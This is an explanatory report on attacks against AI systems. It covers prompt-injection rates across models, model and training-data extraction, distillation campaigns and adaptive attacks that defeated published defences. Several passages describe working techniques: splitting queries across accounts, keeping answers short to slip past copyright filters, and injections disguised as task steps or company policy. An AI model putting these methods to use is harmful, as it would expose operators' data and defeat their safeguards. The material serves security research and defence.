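In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. One reason was that weak models often followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task. By spring 2025, there was little relation between how capable a model was and how easy it was to attack. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly more secure, and letting models reason for longer did not reliably make them more secure.

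In late 2025 more capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but the correlation (−0.31 across 13 models) could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 per cent on Kimi. Among Anthropic's models the rate fell as size increased, from 1.3 per cent for Haiku 4.5, the smallest, to 1.0 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, the largest. A developer's training methods probably matter more than a model's size. Buyers cannot assume that a more capable model is safer, but if a developer trains against injection, they can reasonably expect its best model to be safer than its cheaper ones.

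### Developers' own figures

AI companies now publish injection rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The figures depend heavily on the type of agent, the number of attempts and whether extra safeguards around the model were switched on. VentureBeat reported those for Claude Opus 4.6, and later those for Opus 4.8:

| Model | Agent | What the figure counts | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
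|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | Success within 200 attempts | 0% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen | Success on one attempt | 17.8% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Web browser | Share of single attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The rates of 17.8 and 31.5 per cent came from different agents and attacks, so the rise does not mean that Opus became less secure. On the browser test, the older Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7 per cent without safeguards, while Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that was not then on sale, had 5.9 per cent. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

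OpenAI's figures from August 2026 are for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded in 3.77 per cent of attempts on the Sol version, 3.32 per cent on Terra and 2.94 per cent on Luna. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded on Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time. The two companies cannot be ranked on these numbers because each chose its own attacks and test environments. Both have since released newer models.

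Estimating the effect of many attempts from the success rate for one is equally risky. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, the last figure would be over 99 per cent. Some scenarios are evidently much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts at those achieve little. The relevant rate for an operator is the one for the number of attempts an attacker can make. A stranger can send the wholesaler 100 emails at almost no cost. Testing whether the extra safeguards hold up against someone who studies them requires different experiments.

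### From a misled model to a security breach

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the harm an injected sentence can do depends on what the developer and the operator have connected to the model. An attacker can steal data only if the system can access private data, takes in outside text and can send data out. The wholesaler's assistant meets all three conditions because it can read every mailbox, accepts email from anyone and can write to any address. Without the private data, an injected sentence could extract nothing of value; without outside text, a stranger could not deliver the sentence; and without a way to send data out, the model might collect the customer list but could not pass it on.

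Outside text that could mislead an agent is easy to overlook, because it includes shared documents, calendar invitations and text inside images, and it need not look like an instruction. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used pop-ups with ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again, and hid the harmful part in a button's link. The ways an agent can leak data are also easy to overlook. Sending email is an obvious one, but an agent can also leak data by opening a web page, because the address it requests can contain data. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved a request of this kind.

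An attack can do harm without stealing data. In the attack on the deadline email, no information left the company. The attacker needed only a way to get text to an assistant that had permission to change the inbox. An agent that can delete files or make payments therefore needs limits on those actions too, even if it handles nothing secret.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the user left more to the agent. In the banking part of AgentDojo, the attacks that *AutoDojo* generated succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 66.7 per cent of the time when the user's request left the most open, 23.2 per cent when it left less open and 13.9 per cent when it was fully specified. A request to deal with whatever a letter asks for gives the model a reason to follow the letter, unlike a request to pay a stated amount to a stated account.

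The wholesaler could not remove all outside text or every way of sending data out without making the assistant useless, because its job is to read strangers' messages and answer them. But the company could limit the assistant's access to private data. If the software gave the assistant only the product catalogue and the sender's own orders, it could not comply with an injected request for the customer list because it would not have the list.

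## Experiments that extract models and training data

Restricting the data that a deployed model can read does not protect what the model learned in training. Anyone who can query a model may be able to use its answers to work out its parameters, train a copy or recover some of its training data. These attacks happen in the deployment phase, but how much training data a model can reveal depends partly on choices made during design and development.

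### Solving for the parameters of a small model

Suppose a company sells fraud scores to shops. Its model is a logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. The model has two inputs, the size of a payment in thousands of pounds (*x*₁) and the customer's years with the bank (*x*₂), and the probability of fraud *p* satisfies

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

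The left-hand side is called the log-odds. An attacker who wants to copy the model needs the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the constant *b*. Each query gives one linear equation, so three suitable queries are enough:

| Payment | Years with the bank | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 0 | 4.74% | −3.0 |
| £2,000 | 0 | 11.92% | −2.0 |
| £1,000 | 1 | 2.93% | −3.5 |

Another £1,000 raises the log-odds by 1, so *w*₁ is 1. Another year lowers them by 0.5, so *w*₂ is −0.5, and *b* must then be −4. The attacker can now calculate the score for any payment without paying for a query. The attacker could not have worked out *w*₂ from three payments by new customers.

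A logistic regression with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, so *d* + 1 suitable queries recover it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models of this kind with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner used, so a model that was expensive to train can be cheap to copy. On Amazon's prediction service, the team used 1,485 queries to copy a model they had trained in their own account. The copying took two and a half minutes and cost 15 cents. Small neural networks required more queries because their equations are not linear. A copy that was more than 99.9 per cent accurate took 5,410 queries on average.

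A copied model can also expose training data. The team used 41,216 queries to copy a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people, then reconstructed recognisable images of all 40 from the copy. Reconstructing the images directly from the original model would have taken about 800,000 queries.

### One layer of a commercial language model

No one has a comparable method for a whole large language model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered only the last layer, which turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but if the model calculates all their scores from 2,048 internal numbers, at most 2,048 lists of scores can be independent. Any further list is a combination of earlier ones. An attacker can learn the number of internal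 numbers, called the model's width, by collecting lists for many prompts and counting how many are independent. The same lists reveal the layer itself, up to a linear transformation that the attacker cannot determine.

OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. The team could therefore bring any token into the top five and assemble each complete list piece by piece. This cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team measured the width and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed that the widths were right.

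OpenAI and Google then changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Removing the option to raise scores would stop the attack, but the option also has legitimate uses, such as restricting a model to certain words. Forbidding customers to raise scores and obtain probabilities in the same request would keep both features and make the attack about ten times as expensive. The team saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers, so a thief who wanted the whole model would probably try to steal the file in an ordinary break-in.

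### Copying a model by training on its answers

A competitor does not need a model's exact parameters if it can train its own model to behave similarly. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models. In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. It published its first account in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June it gave US senators a figure for Alibaba, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). It published much larger figures in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

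| Anthropic's account | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | April to June | Nearly 29 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
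| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

According to Anthropic, the companies mostly used networks of fraudulent accounts. Several wanted Claude's reasoning as well as its answers, since a model can learn more from worked solutions than from answers alone.

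These are Anthropic's figures about its competitors, and outsiders cannot check how it identified them. The number of exchanges may also overstate how much training material the companies obtained. Anthropic says Moonshot used Claude to answer its customers' requests and saved at least some of those exchanges, while Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also reported that distillation significantly improved models in its own experiments, using fewer exchanges than these. This makes the threat plausible but does not measure how much any of the Chinese models gained.

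In September, a joint advisory from the US government's NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on distillation by Chinese companies supported the accusations. The agencies named six companies, five of which Anthropic had also named. This only partly corroborates the accusations, because the agencies may have relied on data from the same developers. Some of their dates are also wrong. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that.

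*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission, which the ministry's general defence of distillation does not address.

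### How membership inference works

Membership inference is possible because models tend to fit their training data better than other data. A language model usually gives a text lower perplexity if it trained on that text. But a well-known proverb has low perplexity in any model, so stronger attacks compare the target model with similar models that did not train on the text. If a patient's notes have a perplexity of 12 in a hospital's model and about 30 in the others, the hospital's model probably trained on them.

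Researchers often report an attack's average accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, which can be misleading. Suppose an attacker has the names of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the hospital's data:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members correctly identified | 80% | 10% |
| Non-members wrongly identified (false-positive rate) | 20% | 0.01% |
| Average accuracy | 80% | 55% |
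| People identified as members | 20,600 | About 110 |
| Share of those who really were members | 4% | 91% |

Attack A scores much better on average, but it is nearly always wrong when it identifies a patient as a member of the training data. Attack B misses most members, but any patient it identifies has almost certainly lost their privacy. A useful test therefore reports how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate.

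Another common measure is AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Like average accuracy, AUC can be low even when an attack reliably identifies a few people as members. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that neither measure reflects the true risk from language models and calls for a standard benchmark with several measures.

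### Disputed tests on large language models

Many tests on language models had a more basic flaw, which is that members and non-members could be told apart without using the model. If the members are news articles from before 2023 and the non-members are later ones, a program can separate them by looking for recent names and dates. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such "blind" methods have done far better than published attacks on the same tests. High scores on those tests are therefore not evidence that the models leaked anything.

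Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using models whose developers have published the training data and copies of the model saved during training. They count text that a saved copy had already processed as a member, and text from later in the same training run as a non-member. Both come from the same mixture of sources, so an attack has to rely on a difference in the model's behaviour.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026), from the University of Melbourne, reports another carefully matched test, of 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of open language models. The best attack had an AUC of only 0.68. When the researchers deliberately used different kinds of text for members and non-members, some attacks' scores changed by up to 0.42, enough to make a useless attack look excellent. Selected mathematical material was much easier to detect than the rest.

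Current attacks are poor at detecting whether a language model was trained on an ordinary document. One likely reason is that developers train these models on enormous collections of text and repeat most documents only a few times, if at all. A hospital that trains a small model repeatedly on a few thousand records may expose its patients much more.

### Recovering memorised text

A model can reveal its training data more directly by reproducing it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. Two models refused at first, so the team used a jailbreak that submitted randomly altered versions of the request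 until one worked.

The team counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models trained on, but a model is extremely unlikely to produce such long matches by chance. These were the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak attempts |
|---|---|---|
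| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of three other books. The figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the team used different settings for each. They may not apply to a typical book either, because the team mostly chose titles that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised. Even so, most attempts on books in copyright recovered 10 per cent or less. In December 2025, three months after the team told the companies, the method still worked on some of the systems.

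Famous books are so exposed to extraction partly because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that text is easier to extract when it is duplicated or over-represented in the training data, and also when it is rare. Private text can be both repeated and rare. If a supplier's bank details appear at the foot of 500 of the wholesaler's old emails and nowhere else, a model trained on those emails may memorise the details.

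Larger models have more capacity to store individual texts, but recent evidence on the effect of size is mixed. In the tests on OLMo 2, membership inference became more accurate as models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off at 32 billion. Those tests measured whether an attacker could detect that a text was in the training data, which is easier than making the model reproduce it.

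### What the defences achieve, and what they cost

The simplest defence against model extraction is to return less precise answers. If the company in the fraud example rounded its probabilities to whole percentages, the attacker would calculate weights of about 0.95 and −0.53 instead of 1 and −0.5. For a £6,000 payment by a customer of two years, the copy would then give a fraud risk of 68 per cent instead of 73 per cent. That estimate is wrong but still useful to the attacker. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect, while rounding to two or three weakened the attack without stopping it.

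A service can go further and return only a label, such as "fraud" or "legitimate". Copying a simple linear model then took about 50 times as many queries, or 2,050 on average, which would still have cost only about 21 cents at Amazon's 2016 prices. Honest customers would also lose the probabilities, which a shop might need to decide which payments to check by hand.

Limits on query rates apply to each account, so an attacker can evade them by spreading queries over many accounts. Anthropic reported that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of under 860 a day per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily send. A limit low enough to stop the copying would have hurt ordinary business users. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, asks some users to prove their identity and shows only a summary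 of Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new measures reduced the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the reduction in reasoning tokens, so competitors may still be able to train on Claude's final answers. The measures also affect honest users. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), fewer than 0.1 per cent of the detectors' results are false positives, but Anthropic may charge customers for legitimate requests that it blocks. The US agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected copiers, which could be worse than blocking for an honest customer under suspicion, who might not notice the change.

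To stop models from reproducing memorised text, some companies filter the output for copyrighted material. Ahmed and colleagues found that keeping each answer short helped them get past such filters, presumably because a short passage looks less like copying than a whole chapter. A stricter filter would catch more but also block legitimate quotations.

Before training, developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the data. This is easy for identical files, but different files can also contain the same text, such as thousands of quotations from a famous novel or 500 emails with the same bank details at the foot. Looser matching would find more of these repeats, but it would take more computation and discard some useful text that only looks similar. Removing duplicates also leaves single copies in place, and an attacker may still be able to extract a rare one. Differential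 privacy helps protect single copies too, but usually makes the model less accurate.

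## Tests of defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks. This takes little effort and makes results easy to compare, but a real attacker can find out how a defence works and design an attack to beat it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) compared how ten defences performed against both kinds of attack. One defence gave a classifier of handwritten digits an eleventh possible answer, "adversarial", and trained it to choose that answer for altered images. The classifier caught 98.5 per cent of adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the defended classifier, so that it also searched for images that avoided the eleventh answer. The attack succeeded every time, and the average change to an image was only 10 per cent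 larger than before.

Adaptive tests make an assumption similar to one cryptographers have made since the nineteenth century, that an attacker knows everything about a system except its secret keys. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, so its designer has to show that there is none. A certificate of robustness can show this for very small changes to an input. An experiment can show only that the testers found no way through, so its value depends on how hard they tried.

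### Why a low success rate may not be enough

If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance down to 5 per cent, the defence would have to let through only about 1 in 2,000 attempts. A short test can also mislead, because a defence that lets through 1 per cent of attacks has a 37 per cent chance of stopping all 100 attacks in a test.

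Real attempts are not independent, so researchers have to measure the effect of trying again. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured it for jailbreaks on two small open models. They first submitted each of 300 harmful requests from a standard collection once. Then they let a second language model write its own jailbreaks, with up to ten attempts at each request.

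| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The self-reminder adds a note after the user's message telling the model to refuse harmful requests. Spotlighting marks the message and tells the model to treat it as data. The layered defence does both, then has the model review its own answer in a fresh context before releasing it. On Llama, spotlighting appeared at least as good as the self-reminder against the fixed prompts, but it failed almost twice as often with ten attempts, so a developer who relied on the fixed test could have chosen the weaker defence.

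Most of the increase on Qwen came from the attacker trying repeatedly rather than learning from the replies. In a sample of 100 requests, the attacker beat the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it knew only that each attempt had failed, so hiding the replies would have helped little.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose defences of four types:

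- Three add wording to the prompt. Spotlighting is one. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds a passage that software has optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Four use a separate model to detect attacks: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
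- Two rely on something the attacker is unlikely to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret code and flags any text that stops it from doing so. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags actions that occur in both runs, since the outside text probably caused them.

The team searched for attacks in four ways, each of which repeatedly proposes attacks, scores them and improves the best. A gradient-based attack calculates which changes to the text would most increase the chance of the output the attacker wants. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks and training rewards it for those that work. In the search-based method, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts over many rounds. The fourth method was an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people took part. The team chose the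 methods most likely to work against each defence rather than trying all four on every one.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, while the search-based attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Attacks using reinforcement learning defeated Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case tested.

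Seven defences are fairly easy to compare, because the team ran them with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace for agents:

| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of search-based attack | Median queries before first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
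| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Spotlighting barely helped on Gemini, even against the fixed attack. The 1 per cent figure came from combining spotlighting with MetaSecAlign's model, which its developers had trained to resist injection. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was a harder target than Gemini. With no added defence, the fixed attack never succeeded against it and the search-based attack succeeded 75 per cent of the time. Spotlighting reduced that to 47 per cent and PIGuard to 49 per cent.

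The successful attacks were often simple. Many presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, so the defence of repeating that task after the outside text did not help. Others read like ordinary company policy, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many genuine messages. The attacker beat MELON by adding a condition that made the injected text take effect only in the first run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about MELON and 95 per cent of the time with that information.

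People were still better attackers than software. Of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the participants together succeeded in all and the search-based attack in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the participants, because a scenario counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. The best individual had a success rate of 75 per cent.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how many resources defeating it would take. Their software also had access to a detector's confidence score, and participants could watch the agent's reasoning, neither of which a stranger emailing a company's assistant would normally see. The 12 headline rates can't be used to rank the defences because they come from different benchmarks and models, following each defence's original tests.

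### Earlier defences that failed the same way

Carlini and Wagner tested ten defences in 2017, all meant to detect adversarial examples. They defeated every one with attacks designed for it. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, the calculation that shows which way to change each pixel. Some added a step with no gradient, such as a filter that cleans the image, and others added randomness. These defences hid the classifier's mistakes from the usual attack without removing them. The team got round the filters by calculating the gradient as if the image passed through unchanged, which is a close approximation when a filter barely alters it. For the defences that used randomness,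 they averaged the gradient over many runs. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but these tests still missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 newer defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and reduced the accuracy of every one. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried, and no single attack would have beaten all 13 defences.

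The problem also affects defences used in the development phase. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied five ways of removing suspicious records before training. Existing poisoning attacks failed against them. The team then placed poisoned records close together, so that none looked like an outlier, and in positions the defences' rules would allow. Adding poisoned records equal to 3 per cent of the clean data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent. The attacker in this test knew the clean training data and the test data, which a real attacker might not.

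Some defences against backdoors assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's internal representation. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* that many existing attacks produce such a cluster. They then designed attacks that do not, and the defences performed poorly against them.

Tests have also underestimated the risk of membership inference. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) found that earlier tests had done so severely. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found that tests of five newer defences had underestimated leakage about tenfold. Those tests used weak attacks and averaged leakage over all the records, whereas Aerni and colleagues measured it on the most vulnerable ones. All five defences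 did worse than training with the noise used in differential privacy, even when there was too little noise to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks bypassed each of eight prompt injection defences more than half the time.

| Year | Technology | Attack the defences were meant to stop | Defences tested | Defences broken |
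|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Image classifiers | Adversarial examples | 10 | 10 |
| 2018 | Image classifiers | Adversarial examples | 9 | 6 fully, 1 partly |
| 2018 | Text classifiers | Data poisoning | 5 | 5 |
| 2020 | Mostly image classifiers | Adversarial examples | 13 | 13, some only partly |
| 2022 | Image classifiers | Backdoors | One family | Performed poorly |
| 2024 | Image classifiers | Membership inference | 5 | 5 |
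| 2025 | Language-model agents | Prompt injection | 8 | 8 |
| 2025 | Language models and agents | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | 12 | 12, most above 90% |

The defences in the table are not a random sample. Researchers choose which defences to attack, and those who fail to break one have less to publish. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this problem by reporting on every defence they had initially selected.

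### Adversarial training

The two defences that survived the 2018 test both used adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered inputs. The better of the two chooses the model's parameters θ to solve

min_θ E[ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

Here *L* is the model's error on an image *x* with correct label *y*, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part searches for the change δ, no larger than ε for any pixel value, that causes the greatest error. The outer part adjusts the model to reduce that error. Because the model keeps changing, the search has to start again at every step.

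On small colour photographs, with changes of up to 8 steps on a scale of 256, this model classified 47 per cent of attacked images correctly. Most of the broken defences managed 0 to 9 per cent on comparable images, while a standard network classifies 95 per cent correctly when nobody attacks it. The other surviving defence, trained partly on examples from a one-step attack that needs less computation, reached only 15 per cent, even though the permitted changes were about half as large.

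*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training still scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and does not protect against types of alteration that were not used in training. The last limitation helps explain why StruQ and MetaSecAlign failed. Their developers trained them on attacks prepared in advance, but Nasr and colleagues argue that only searching for new attacks during training has given meaningful protection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also attributes failures to training on attacks that were too similar. In its tests on a small Qwen model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time.

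### Tests in 2026

Web agents that work from screenshots can be misled by images as well as text. In their pop-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues hid harmful links behind ordinary buttons and tested 11 defences for agents that also read the page's code and 10 for agents that see only the screen. In both groups, an attacker who adapted the pop-ups over at most ten rounds got the agent to complete the harmful action about 92 per cent of the time.

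Adaptation accounts for only part of that figure. The original pop-ups had already succeeded against the defended agents about 80 per cent of the time, because most of the defences did nothing to stop them. Adaptation mattered most against the few defences that had seemed to work. SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in screenshots, had kept the attacks' success rate to 15.9 per cent for agents that read the code and 24.3 per cent for the others. Adapted pop-ups raised those rates to 80.6 and 78.3 per cent.

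Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their own attack pages. The retrained detector stopped every attack on the original pages, but raised false alarms on 39 per cent of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77 per cent for the other. The reported figures do not cover an attacker who adapts to the retrained detector.

The most recent models are much harder to mislead, but not immune. In the Google DeepMind study *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI agents searched for injections and shared notes on what worked. In each of 100 scenarios, they tried to make a model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. This tests whether a model obeys outside text, not whether it recognises danger, so the results do not show how often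 a real attacker could do harm.

With defences outside the model switched off, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted attack in 87 of the 100 scenarios when the attackers had 150 queries, and in 66 when they had up to 320. Three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only one. Within 150 queries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in at least 96 per cent of scenarios when the attackers were weaker models, compared with 87 per cent when they were copies of itself. A defence that passes an adaptive test now may therefore fail as attackers become more capable.

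Testers also need more than one benchmark. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences against prompt injection, found that defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others.

### Restricting what a misled model can do

Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences. Their designers accept that attackers will sometimes mislead the model, so they limit what it can do afterwards. These are mainly design-phase choices. In some, the agent settles on a plan before it reads any outside text, so most of the team's attacks would have failed.

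CaMeL is the best-known example. Suppose an employee asks the wholesaler's assistant to forward a supplier's latest invoice to the accounts department. CaMeL plans the steps from that request alone: find the email, take the invoice and send it to accounts. Text in the email can supply data for these steps but cannot add another step, such as sending out the customer list. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its origin and who may receive it, and ordinary software checks the labels before any action.

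*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Its designers also found that information could leak indirectly, for example through whether an error occurs.

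These results come from fixed attacks, which also made other defences look strong before they were broken. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company that builds on such designs, therefore ran an adaptive test of Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a set of rules. Progent cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack that tried to trick the language model that writes Progent's rules succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. But the share of user tasks completed fell from 45 to about 26 per cent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

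The test was weak because it used a single handwritten attack on a small model, and the disguise meant to fool the rule-writer may also have made the injected text less persuasive to the agent. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that adaptive attackers, including some with inside knowledge, failed in all 12 attempts to authorise an action. Twelve failures alone are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 22 per cent, so confidence in that design must come mainly from the accompanying proof.

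Simple checks outside the model can also work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations of defences against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before releasing it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A known secret is presumably easier to search for than harmful advice, which has no fixed wording.

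Restrictions are least useful when outside text has to determine the action. If an employee asks the assistant to add any meeting requests to the calendar, the assistant must act on what strangers write. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such actions, but people who see many approval prompts tend to accept them without reading them. Restrictions also don't stop an injected sentence from producing a false summary that the employee then believes.

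### The value of raising an attacker's cost

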